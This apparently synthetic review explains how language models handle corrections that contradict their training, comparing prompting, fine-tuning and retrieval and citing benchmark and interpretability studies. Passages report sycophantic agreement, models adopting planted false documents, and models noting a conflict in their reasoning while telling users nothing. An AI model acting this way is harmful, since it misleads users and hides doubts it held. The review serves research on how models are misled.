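# Giving language models new facts that contradict what they learned: prompting, fine-tuning and retrieval compared

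## What a knowledge conflict is and how to tell whether a model has one

A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between what a language model learned in training and information it is given later. Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to predict how a text continues. In the process they also pick up facts, such as who holds an office or which functions a programming library offers. Some of those facts were wrong in the source text, and others go out of date after training.

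Suppose a model was trained when Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom. A user tells it that Keir Starmer is prime minister and asks where the prime minister's spouse was born. Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty, was born in Hubli, India, and Starmer's wife, Victoria Starmer, was born in London. A model that uses the correction will answer London, while one that answers Hubli is still relying on Sunak being prime minister, even if its reply begins by naming Starmer.

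*Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question to introduce TRACK (Testing Reasoning Amid Conflicting Knowledge), a benchmark of 1,500 problems. Correct facts often helped less on these problems than one would expect. The paper dates such questions September 2025. Starmer became prime minister on 5 July 2024, but Andy Burnham replaced him on 20 July 2026 (Scripps News, *Andy Burnham officially takes over as Britain's prime minister*, 2026), so without a date, "Starmer" would now be an outdated answer.

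### Parametric knowledge and the ways to add to it

A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can output when the prompt doesn't supply it. The name comes from the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The weights contain no separate list of facts that a developer could correct by hand.

A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Among the models that Feng and colleagues tested, Llama-3.2 has a cutoff of December 2023, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini of June 2024, and Qwen-3 of September 2024. Only Qwen-3's cutoff falls after Starmer's appointment, and its training text can include only about two months of news with Starmer in office, compared with about twenty months with Sunak. A cutoff date is therefore a weak guide to which name a model will give.

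An injected fact is one that a model receives after its original training. The simplest way to inject a fact is to write it in the prompt next to the question. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small set of new text, which changes the weights so that the prompt doesn't need to contain the fact. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added alongside them. This takes much less memory because the matrices contain far fewer numbers than the model. In retrieval, a program searches a store of facts or documents when a question arrives and places what it finds in the prompt. A retrieved fact thus reaches the model in the same way as a prompted one, but the search program may select the wrong fact.

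Retrieval, continued training and knowledge editing all have known drawbacks. The survey *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) points out that retrieval makes conflicts inevitable, since the old fact stays in the weights. Continued training on new text takes a lot of computing and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier knowledge. Knowledge editing, which alters the weights to change particular facts, can leave the model inconsistent with itself.

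The question about the prime minister's spouse is a multi-hop question, meaning that its answer depends on two or more linked facts. The model must identify the prime minister, then the prime minister's spouse, then the spouse's birthplace. If the user tells the model that Starmer is prime minister and then asks who the prime minister is, the model only needs to repeat that fact. To say where the spouse was born, it must use the new fact as a premise. Feng and colleagues call this propagation, and they exclude cases where the injected fact is itself the final answer. They compare a closed-book condition, where the model is given only the question, with an open-book condition, where it is also given the facts it lacked.

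The chain also shows that some facts are harder to inject than others. For a model that answers "Sunak", the statement that Starmer is prime minister is a conflicting fact because it contradicts the model's stored answer. Victoria Starmer's birthplace may be an unknown fact, for which the model has no stored answer. A user who supplies only the first fact may correct the model about the prime minister and still get the wrong city because the model lacks the birthplace. Anyone who judges an injection method by the final answer alone can't tell whether this happened or the model kept using Sunak.

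### Prompt against memory, document against document, memory against itself

Xu and colleagues sort knowledge conflicts by where the two contradictory pieces of information are. In a context-memory conflict, the prompt contradicts the weights, as when the prompt names Starmer as prime minister but the model learned that it was Sunak. Feng and colleagues use "knowledge conflict" only for this type. In an inter-context conflict, two texts in the prompt contradict each other, as when a search returns articles from 2023 and 2025 that name different prime ministers. In an intra-memory conflict, the weights produce different answers when the user rephrases the question.

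The categories are still in use, but the word "memory" now has a second meaning. Software agents built on language models often store notes about a user or a task, which developers also call memory. These notes are added to the prompt as text. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore classes a contradiction between an agent's memory and its stored instructions as an inter-context conflict, since neither comes from the model's weights.

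Xu and colleagues trace context-memory conflicts to two causes that call for opposite behaviour. If the world has changed since training, the prompt is right and the model should follow it. If somebody has planted misinformation in the prompt, the model should keep its stored answer. The sentence "Keir Starmer is prime minister" has the same form in both situations, so the model cannot tell them apart from the wording alone. Xu and colleagues conclude that methods for handling conflict have contradictory goals because their designers do not separate the two causes. For a corrected fact, success therefore means only that the model uses a fact known to be true, not that it judges sources well.

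Intra-memory conflict matters when a model is fine-tuned. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) deliberately created such conflicts. They generated short biographies of invented people, including two versions for 1,000 of them that disagreed on a single attribute, such as the university attended. They continued training four language models on this text, and trained comparison copies on the same text with one version of each pair removed. They then examined the prediction forming at each layer. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty fell similarly in both copies until layer 40. After that, the comparison copy continued to converge on one answer, while the copy trained on contradictory text became less certain again as a competing answer gained probability. The same late divergence appeared in all four models.

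Both facts had remained in the weights. Fine-tuning a model on the statement that Starmer is prime minister could likewise leave both Sunak and Starmer in the weights, with the wording of the question determining which one the model names. The parallel is imperfect because Pham and colleagues trained on both versions together, and their attempts to steer the model towards one answer worked markedly less well for real people and events than for invented ones. Still, it is a reason to distrust a single correct answer after fine-tuning. A better check is to rephrase the question and see whether the answer changes, a method that the later survey *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) describes for finding inconsistencies within a model.

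### Testing what the model holds: the TRACK procedure

Whether a correction creates a conflict depends on what the model has already learned. Telling Qwen-3 about Starmer, for example, may not contradict anything it learned. Xu and colleagues warn, in their list of test datasets, that researchers need to select the part of a dataset that matches what the tested model has stored. The first practical step is therefore to ask the model the question before giving it the new fact.

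TRACK does this fact by fact. Feng and colleagues break each problem into atomic facts, the single statements that its solution requires. Their encyclopedia questions need four on average, their coding problems 3.8 and their mathematics problems 5.2. They turn each fact into a probing question with a reference answer and have the tested model answer it ten times. The answers can vary because the model samples its words from a probability distribution. The researchers then use another model, GPT-5-mini, to identify which of the ten answers match the reference in meaning.

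TRACK uses a judge because comparing strings of characters gives misleading results. Its instructions to the judge give the example of "Tim Keller" and "Timothy M. Keller", two names for the same mayor of Albuquerque. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, measured how much knowledge strict matching can hide. On 19,137 general-knowledge questions, Llama-3.1-70B scored 32.3% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When they restricted the model's output to one fixed form of each name, the same model scored 46.0%. A tester who relies on exact matching would therefore find many gaps that do not exist and try to teach the model facts it already had.

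Feng and colleagues define knowledge confidence as the share of the ten answers that are correct. They call a fact "known" if the correct answer appears at least as often as any single wrong answer, and "unknown" otherwise.

Two models can have the same confidence in a fact but get different labels for it. Suppose we ask each model ten times who was prime minister in September 2025. The first answers "Rishi Sunak" six times, "Keir Starmer" three times and something else once. Its confidence is 0.3, and the fact is "unknown" because a wrong answer occurs more often than the correct one. The second answers "Keir Starmer" three times and gives seven different wrong names. Its confidence is also 0.3, but the fact is "known" because no wrong name occurs more than once. By the same rule, the fact would be "known" even if the model gave ten different answers and only one was correct.

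| Ten answers to the probing question | Confidence | Label | What a correction would meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "Rishi Sunak" | 0.0 | unknown | A firmly held wrong answer |
| Ten different wrong names | 0.0 | unknown | No stored answer |
| Six "Rishi Sunak", three "Keir Starmer", one other | 0.3 | unknown | A wrong answer with a weaker right one beside it |
| Three "Keir Starmer", seven different wrong names | 0.3 | known | A faint right answer |
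| Three "Rishi Sunak", three "Sunak", three "Keir Starmer", one other | 0.3 | known | The same state as in the third row |

The last row results from how TRACK scores answers. It merges correct answers by meaning but groups wrong answers only when their text is identical. "Sunak" and "Rishi Sunak" therefore count as different errors, and six votes for the same man split into two groups of three. Because of the tie, TRACK labels the fact "known" even though those six answers are outdated.

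The first two rows show a more serious problem. Ten answers of "Sunak" and ten scattered guesses receive the same confidence and the same label. Ten replies of "I don't know" would too, because the judge treats a non-answer as incorrect. Only the first case is a conflicting fact, and the other two are unknown facts. Feng and colleagues describe everything in the "unknown" group as a place where correct information will induce a conflict, but the ten answers do not support that for unknown facts, where the model has no old answer to displace. A test set with many unknown facts will make an injection method look better at overcoming old answers than it is. The two rows can be separated by the share of the ten answers taken up by the most frequent wrong answer, with its spellings merged, which is 1.0 in the first row and 0.1 in the second.

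Borderline cases are rare, judging by TRACK. Feng and colleagues probed eight models, from Llama-3.2 with one billion parameters up to GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini. (o4-mini uses extended thinking, which means it writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer.) Confidence clustered sharply at 1 for "known" facts and leaned towards 0 for "unknown" ones. The encyclopedia questions produced the most unknown facts, probably because many of the facts are newer than the models' training cutoffs. The OpenAI models and the larger Llama models generally had more known facts than the smaller models.

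This polarisation makes ten samples a reasonable number. If a model would give the correct answer 30% of the time in the long run, the share measured from ten answers is a rough estimate, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. For a model that is right nearly always or nearly never, the error is much smaller and seldom changes the label. The score still doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from no answer, and this problem is worst near 0, where the unknown facts cluster. A model that answers "Sunak" ten times out of ten scores 0, though nothing in its answers suggests that it is aware of a gap, yet Feng and colleagues interpret the cluster near 0 as models being "clearly aware they do not know".

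*When to Trust Context* (2025) replaces the two labels with four tiers. It draws 32 answers per question and sorts facts by the share of answers that are correct. A fact is "highly known" from 0.85 upwards and "maybe known" from 0.30 to 0.85. Both of the 0.3 cases above would fall at the bottom of "maybe known", which seems fairer than splitting them between two labels. But like the two labels, these tiers depend only on the share of correct answers and don't reflect what the wrong answers have in common.

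*KScope* (2025) assigns a model one of five statuses for each question, using a series of statistical tests on how its answers are distributed and whether they are correct. It also criticises two common shortcuts, which are treating a single sampled answer as the model's memory and relying on entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. Entropy can be similar for a model split between two answers and a model that mostly gives one. Five answers of "Sunak" and five of "Starmer" have an entropy of 1 bit, while eight of "Sunak" and two other names once each have 0.92 bits.

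### A stricter filter, and the trouble with yes/no questions

The wording of a question may itself favour an answer, and sampling ten answers to that wording cannot correct that bias. For this reason, *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a study of how arguments in the prompt shift models' stances on disputed issues, uses six neutral phrasings of each issue.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, built a filter to address the same concern. They started with questions that have two or more acceptable answers and tested which answer, if any, a model holds. They showed the model each question with each candidate answer and asked whether the answer was correct, yes or no. They repeated this with several phrasings of the prompt, always taking the model's most probable output. A question passed only if the model accepted the same single answer under every phrasing and rejected the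 alternative.

In the prime minister example, the filter checks the model's answers about Sunak and Starmer separately. If the model answers yes for Sunak and no for Starmer, however the prompt is phrased, then Sunak is its stored answer, and the news about Starmer will conflict with it. If it answers no for both, it has no stored answer among the candidates, and the question is discarded. TRACK's "unknown" label covers both cases, but the filter distinguishes them. It doesn't need a correct answer to do this, because it checks only whether the model's answers are consistent across phrasings.

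A model may also say yes to both names. Yes/no questions are prone to this because of sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with whatever the user seems to assert, and "Is the prime minister Keir Starmer?" already suggests an answer. A tester who asked only that question would conclude that the model is up to date, while one who asked only about Sunak would conclude that it is out of date. Sun and colleagues cite evidence that larger models and models trained to follow instructions are more sycophantic, so using a better model may not solve the problem. Their own filter still uses yes/no questions, but it also requires the model to reject the alternative, which catches a model that agrees with everything. They acknowledge that some sycophancy remains, and they treat the surviving questions as a lower bound on what the model holds.

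The bound can be very low. Out of roughly 13,700 questions, 177 survived for OLMo2-7B, 456 for OLMo2-13B, 2,893 for Mistral-7B and 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B. The most that survived for any model was 7,250, for GPT-5.2. These counts are not a reliable measure of how much a model knows. Only 4,250 questions survived for Qwen2.5-14B, fewer than for the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. A question can fail because the model has no answer or because it agreed with both, and the totals don't separate the two cases. Each model is also tested on a different set of questions, so two models' scores on their own conflicts are not strictly comparable.

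A stance that passes the filter may not reappear in another format. Sun and colleagues later gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options, told them to answer from their own knowledge, and placed a passage beside each question that supported the answer the filter had identified. GPT-5.2 chose that answer 89.2% of the time, so its yes/no stance did not carry over in roughly one case in nine, even with a supporting passage. The overall trends in the results held when the researchers kept only the items that models answered perfectly under these supporting conditions. To learn what a model will do in an application, it is therefore better to probe it in the format the application uses, such as open questions if users will ask them or working code if the model will write code.

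Whether the model's remembered answers are right or outdated matters as much as how strictly the questions are selected. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (2026) keeps only questions that every tested model repeatedly answers correctly from memory, then supplies text that contradicts those answers. This guarantees a conflict, but the weights are right and the prompt is wrong, so the results show how models resist false statements. Testing whether a model takes up a true correction requires questions to which it gives the same outdated answer every time, as in the Sunak example, where all ten answers were the same.

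## Putting the new fact in the prompt

A model can usually read a correction in its prompt, but researchers disagree about how often it uses the correction. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, contrasts two results. By that account, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, found that models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it, while Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, found that models followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. The original papers don't support either figure as a general rate.

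### Where 47% and 96% come from

Longpre and colleagues tested readers, which are models that answer a question from a passage found by a search program. They fine-tuned the readers on question-answering datasets and then replaced every mention of the correct answer in a passage with another name. For example, they replaced Saint Peter with Mary Quant, a British fashion designer, in a passage about the gates of heaven. They counted only questions that the reader had answered correctly from the original passage.

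The 47% figure does not appear in the paper's text or tables. Longpre and colleagues report that readers went back to the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. After training on NewsQA, which asks about news articles, they did so up to 75% of the time. Readers also often gave a third answer that was neither the old name nor the new one. To leave those cases out, the researchers calculated a memorization ratio:

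memorization ratio = old answers / (old answers + new answers)

If a model gives the old answer 20% of the time, the new one 50% and something else 30%, the ratio is 20/(20 + 50), or 29%. This looks worse than the 20% rate of old answers because the ratio excludes answers that are neither old nor new.

For the reader trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. The researchers swapped names in the same way both times, so the difference must come from what the reader had learned. Readers trained on passages that often lacked the answer were also more likely to ignore the passage later.

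The 96% figure applies to one model on one dataset. Xie and colleagues asked each model a question, then had ChatGPT write a coherent passage supporting a different answer. They discarded passages that did not clearly support that answer, and questions on which the model changed its answer when shown its own stated reasons. The model then chose between its remembered answer, the contradicting answer and "uncertain". Given two contradicting passages and none supporting its remembered answer, ChatGPT had a memorization ratio of 3.7% on PopQA, a dataset of simple questions about people, places and creative works. GPT-4's ratio was 8.9% and PaLM2's was 15.8%. On StrategyQA, whose true-or-false questions require several facts, the ratio ranged from 2.6% for ChatGPT to 44.9% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

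Xie and colleagues also ran the name-swapping method on the same models, which gives a more useful comparison than the two headline figures. The models tended to keep their old answers when names were swapped, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and PaLM2. In one example, the passage said that London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The rest of the sentence still pointed to the old answer. Since the models were the same, the passages must account for much of the gap.

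It is less clear which property of the passages matters. The written passages were more coherent than the edited ones, but they also added supporting details. One gave Néma, a town in Mauritania, as the capital of France and cited the French government's website. Length had a separate effect when the prompt gave ChatGPT evidence for both answers. ChatGPT chose the contradicting answer 56.7% of the time when both answers had a full passage, and 18.8% when the researchers cut the contradicting passage to the bare answer. Cutting the passage for the remembered answer in the same way made almost no difference.

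### A lone sentence, an earlier answer and an instruction

Jeripity Venkata argues that the earlier studies disagree because they put models in different situations. If a contradicting document stands alone, whether the model follows it should depend on the document's quality. If the model's own answer is also in the conversation, the result should depend more on how well the model knows the fact. An instruction about which source to use can reverse either result.

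To test this, Jeripity Venkata split 450 PopQA questions into three groups of 150 by how many Wikipedia readers look up the subject each month. Each question came with one sentence that stated a different answer as fact, such as the name of another film director. In one condition, the sentence came directly before the question. In another, the model answered the question first and then received a message with the same sentence, presented as coming from a new source that disagreed. In a further experiment with 100 questions, the models received instructions either to use only the document or to rely on their own knowledge.

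The table shows how often each model gave the answer in the contradicting sentence. "Obscure" and "famous" are the least and most viewed groups.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | Obscure, after its own answer | Famous, after its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
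| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

A single unsupported sentence changed nearly every answer from four of the five models. Most models were harder to correct once they had given their own answer, particularly on famous subjects. DeepSeek's figure in the second column is low partly because about a quarter of its replies hedged and gave neither answer. When told to use only the document, all five models did so essentially every time.

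This suggests that a correction works better if the user states it before the model answers. A user who asks Claude who the prime minister is, reads "Rishi Sunak" and then objects is in a harder position, and the fame of prime ministers may add to the difficulty. Reminding a model of its answer within a single message had less effect. When the prompt included "You said" followed by the earlier answer, GPT-5.5 still followed the contradicting sentence 98.2% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the drop to 84.0% in the two-message version to the structure of the conversation. However, only the two-message version announced that a new source disagreed, and that warning may have caused some of the resistance.

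There is a larger problem with reading these rates as success at overcoming old answers. Without any document, Claude answered only 52% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek 39.6%. The remaining answers include guesses, which are easy to replace. Jeripity Venkata did split the results by whether the unaided answer was correct, though only for the single-message reminder. Llama followed the contradicting sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. For Claude the two rates were 95.4% and 93.2%, so mixing the questions matters much less there. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate on famous subjects. Its results table has this as the rate on obscure ones, and 71.0% for famous ones.)

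The account explains some of the earlier findings better than others. Xie and colleagues had already tested prompts that included support for the remembered answer. When the evidence went from two passages against that answer to one on each side, ChatGPT's memorization ratio on PopQA rose from 3.7% to 43.0% and GPT-4's from 8.9% to 65.4%. GPT-4's ratio reached 80% on the most popular subjects, which fits the idea that well-known facts are harder to override once the model's own answer is in the prompt. But models in the study generally sided with the majority of the evidence, so the loss of a majority against the remembered answer may also explain the increases.

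The claim about lone documents is less well supported. Jeripity Venkata used only short, assertive sentences and acknowledges that the experiment did not vary their quality, so the claim depends on the comparison by Xie and colleagues. The account also leaves out the reader models of 2021, which kept answers from training far more often than other answers when the passages were equally clumsy. Llama shows a similar pattern. Given a single sentence, it adopted the new answer for 94.7% of obscure subjects and 72.0% of famous ones. Some of the rejections were reasonable, since one sentence named an Assyrian king as the father of the American senator Rand Paul, but in most of the rejected cases Llama had learned the correct answer. How well a model has learned a fact can therefore matter even when the correction is the only text it is given.

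### What the task asks the model to use

The instruction had the largest effect in Jeripity Venkata's experiments, but Sun and colleagues found it much less reliable. They gave six models the same underlying conflicts in five kinds of task:

- copying a sentence from a passage
- answering from the passage alone
- answering from the model's own knowledge, with the passage as a distraction
- giving both the passage's answer and the remembered one
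- answering from two passages that disagree, as after a search

They also varied whether the passage supported the model's stored answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If the stored answer is that an asteroid impact caused the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction is that the gravity of Mars caused them, and an implausible one is that a dance party did.

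Conflict with what the models had learned hardly affected copying, but it reduced accuracy when they had to answer from the passage alone, even though they were instructed to set aside what they knew. The drop was largest for GPT-5.2, which scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with supporting passages. Jeripity Venkata, by contrast, found that models followed a similar instruction almost perfectly. The tasks may explain the difference. Jeripity Venkata's models only had to repeat one sentence, while those of Sun and colleagues often had to rephrase the passage or draw an inference from it before choosing among four options.

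When told to answer from its own knowledge instead, GPT-5.2 relied too much on the passages. Its accuracy was 89.2% with supporting passages, 71.8% with implausible contradictions and 33.7% with plausible ones. These questions have several acceptable answers, so the plausible passages were not necessarily false, but the model was still supposed to ignore them. In Jeripity Venkata's version, GPT-5.5 gave the document's answer only 6.1% of the time, but the document was a single sentence and the prompt warned that the document might contain errors. Sun and colleagues varied the strength of the instruction, which changed overall accuracy but not how the three passage types ranked.

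Explaining why the passage contradicted the model's answer made models rely on the passage more. This helped when they were supposed to use the passage and hurt when they were not. On the passage-only task, repeating the passage to match the added length helped as much or more, so a good part of the explanation's benefit may come from repetition. Many of the errors that remained after repetition favoured the answer that appeared most often in the prompt.

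The same weakness can affect grading, because a judge model is also supposed to use only the text it is given. In one case, GPT-4o rejected a reply about treating toothache at home because the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil, even though the reply matched both the passage and the reference. On 50 examples, GPT-4o's agreement with human graders was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, compared with 0.90 between the humans. Similarly, a judge that learned "Sunak" in training could mark "Starmer" wrong and count a successful correction as a failure.

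### Real documents that correct real errors

Most of these experiments replaced a model's answer with an arbitrary one and counted how often the model accepted it. In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) instead collected questions that a model answered wrongly from memory and gave it a real document containing the correct answer. This setup is much closer to correcting an outdated fact.

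The experiments used six question-answering datasets, with detailed results for three open models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B). The models kept their old wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. On average, Llama2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B switched to the correct answer about 77% of the time and to a different wrong answer about 21% of the time.

So the most common failure was misreading, which a test would miss if it only checked whether the old answer was gone. The low rate of kept answers is probably also partly due to guessing, since the researchers collected only one unaided answer per question.

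When a model did keep its old answer, that answer often appeared in the document. For example, one question was who headlined the 2016 Super Bowl halftime show. The document named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest, and Beyoncé was the model's old answer. Having the old answer in the document raised the chance of keeping it by 4.0 to 10.7 percentage points for Llama2-7B and by 2.1 to 10.0 points for Mixtral-8x7B.

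Kortukov and colleagues tested whether models keep an old answer because it appears in the prompt, by adding and removing it. When they added it after the document under the words "Unrelated text", Llama2-7B kept its old answer 12.0% of the time on one dataset, SQuAD, up from 0.4%. Masking the old answer where it occurred naturally made models keep it less often but did not make them more accurate. They mostly switched to another wrong answer, which suggests that the passages were hard to read in any case.

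A news report about a new office-holder nearly always names the old one. An article on Starmer's appointment will mention Sunak several times, often in the same sentence as Starmer, and this is the condition under which these models kept giving old answers. Writing "Starmer, not Sunak" in a prompt also puts the old answer in front of the model. Kortukov and colleagues did not compare such phrasings, and their models are now old, but stating only the new fact avoids the risk. It also leaves out other people, such as guests and runners-up, whom a model might name by mistake.

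### Corrections inside long prompts

Developers often put a correction in a prompt that also contains a long conversation or many documents. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Unseen*, tested whether the surrounding text matters. They selected 300 examples each for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in which the model always gave the same answer from memory. They then inserted a passage that agreed or disagreed with that answer and surrounded it with increasing amounts of irrelevant text.

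Both models did better when the passage agreed with what they had learned, and the gap widened as the prompt grew, reaching 10 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The share of answers that came from memory and contradicted the passage also rose with prompt length. Fu and colleagues interpret this as growing reliance on parametric knowledge.

The experiment can't exclude a simpler explanation, which is that the model may fail to find the passage in a long prompt and answer from memory. It would then still be right when the passage agrees with its memory, and give the old answer when the passage contradicts it. The gap in accuracy between the two cases would widen with length even if the model never rejected a correction it had read. Under either explanation, the user gets the same result and a shorter prompt should help.

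Making a model better at finding text in the prompt can also make it worse at ignoring irrelevant text. Fu and colleagues tried STRING, a method that changes how a model represents distances between words so that it can handle longer prompts. STRING improved answers that had to come from the prompt. But when the text in the prompt was irrelevant and the model already knew the answer, STRING made the model more likely to extract a wrong answer from that text.

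Propagation often requires a model to combine a fact in the prompt with one it remembers, as when a prompt names Starmer but leaves his wife's birthplace to the model's memory. Fu and colleagues tested this combination, though with facts that didn't contradict what the model had learned. They hid an invented statement about an author's favourite thing in a long text and asked about "the person who wrote" a certain book, so the model had to recall the author before it could find the statement. Llama-3.1-8B found the statement at least 98% of the time when asked for it directly. When it also had to recall the author, and the text contained three other random facts, it succeeded 67% of the time with short answers. The 70-billion-parameter version reached only 72%, while Qwen2.5-72B reached 98%. A model's ability to find an injected fact is therefore a poor guide to whether it can combine that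 fact with what it remembers.

### How Anthropic updates Claude through its prompt

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, puts new facts in the prompt in its own apps. Every conversation there begins with a system prompt, a text from the developer that precedes the user's first message. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, this prompt provides up-to-date information, such as which models and products currently exist. Updates to it do not apply to the API, through which other companies build on Claude, so those companies have to supply new facts themselves.

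Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quotes a notice from the system prompt of Claude Opus 5. According to the notice, Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, suspended access to them on 12 June because of US export controls, and restored it on 1 July. These events came after the model's training data ended, according to the notice, so they were not among the facts it learned in training. The notice also includes instructions to confirm the events if asked and to look for newer information when search is available.

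The prompt published on 1 September in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also contains what is probably a conflicting fact. It directs people who ask for help with an eating disorder to the National Alliance for Eating Disorders helpline instead of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) helpline, which no longer operates. A model trained on years of web pages is likely to have learned the NEDA line. The prompt names the old helpline and explains the change, so Anthropic accepts the risk of mentioning an outdated answer to rule it out explicitly. Neither page gives figures for how often the models comply.

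### When the supplied fact is false

A high rate of following the prompt is desirable only when the prompt is correct. Longpre and colleagues and Jeripity Venkata mostly gave models false statements, and so did Xie and colleagues whenever a model's own answer was correct, so their results measure how easily models can be misled as much as how easily they can be corrected. Wu, Wu and Zou studied this problem in 2024 with ClashEval, a benchmark that pairs questions with documents containing deliberate errors and tests whether models repeat them.

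Newer models still often adopt false answers from the prompt. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on facts that all five knew. It used two existing datasets, plus 86 questions in psychology, economics and health that each came with a document arguing for a wrong option. In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, whose claims tend to be openly absurd. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their correct answers most often.

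Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model had learned. When a response mentioned the conflict, the model usually kept the correct answer, although Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still adopted the false one. Gemini and the two open-weight models noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in their explanations to the user, so some users received a false answer with no warning even though the model's reasoning had noted the conflict.

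The researchers then asked the models to do practical tasks based on the same false documents, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 tended to do the task and correct the claim, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused. On these tasks, all five models flagged nearly all of the least plausible claims but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones.

True corrections are usually plausible too, so it is difficult to protect a model from false statements without making it harder to update. Jeripity Venkata suggests a system prompt that instructs the model to check claims from unverified sources against its own knowledge. The experiments support this defence, at least for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini, which accepted the contradicting sentence no more than 12% of the time when told to rely on what they had learned. But the check works only for facts that have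 not changed since training. A model that learned that Sunak was prime minister will reject the news that Starmer has replaced him.

Information about the source, such as who published a document and when, can help. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* cites 2026 work by Zhou and colleagues in which the stated origin of a false medical claim, such as an official guideline, changed how often models accepted it. Developers could therefore use source labels to mark trusted corrections, though attackers could forge them. Asking the model to report every conflict and leave the decision to the user avoids this problem, but it may also make the model less likely to use the new fact. In the multiple-choice tests, models that flagged a conflict mostly kept their remembered answer. That answer was always correct in those tests, so it is still unknown whether a model that flags a true correction would use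 it.

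## Making a model give the prompt more weight

A developer who knows a correction is true may want the model to follow it even where the model would otherwise rely on its training. Several methods for this came from research into what happens inside a network when the prompt conflicts with information stored in its weights.

### Where the two answers meet

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Feed-forward layers process each token separately and add much of what the model has learned about it. At the last token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next, and a higher logit means a higher probability.

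In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) traced such a conflict through the layers of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?", using only questions that it answered correctly without the false statement. They then switched off parts of the network and measured how the probability of the answer changed. Feed-forward layers mattered mainly early in the network, where they added information to the model's representations of the prompt's words. Attention mattered in the middle and late layers. The last token first received information about the question, then "Paris" from the word "France" and "Rome" from the word "Rome". When the model answered "Paris", blocking the path from "Rome" made that answer more probable.

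The two answers therefore first interact in the later layers of the network. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, also found that their scores separated decisively only in the second half of the network, in every model family they tested.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, looked for individual heads that decide whether the model answers with the memorised capital or the one in the prompt. Each head adds to the final scores, so they could calculate how far it shifted them towards either capital. They used the term "memory heads" for heads that consistently shifted the scores towards the memorised capital. Heads that shifted them towards the prompt's capital are now usually called context heads.

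In Pythia-1.4b, a small open model with 384 attention heads, Yu and colleagues multiplied the contribution of one memory head by −0.7, which reversed its direction. Over 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that named the prompt's city rose from 26% to 86.2%, and the share that named the memorised city fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening a context head had a much weaker effect.

That memory head mostly promoted geographical words and was not a general switch between memory and prompt. When Yu and colleagues applied the same setting to CounterFact, a dataset of facts on many subjects, the model gave fewer memorised answers, but it also gave fewer answers from the prompt and more that were neither.

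Jin and colleagues removed sets of heads instead of rescaling one. With their method, PH3, eight models gave the prompt's answer to questions about capitals 88.8% of the time on average, up from 50.3%. Removing context heads instead raised the use of memorised answers from 49.7% to 93.7%.

An attention head can favour the stored answer without retrieving it, by suppressing the answer given in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer over the true one in 96% of cases. Two heads contributed most of the support for "Apple" by attending to "Google" and lowering its score. When the researchers multiplied these heads' attention to "Google" by five, the model favoured the true answer in 50% of cases, up from 4%.

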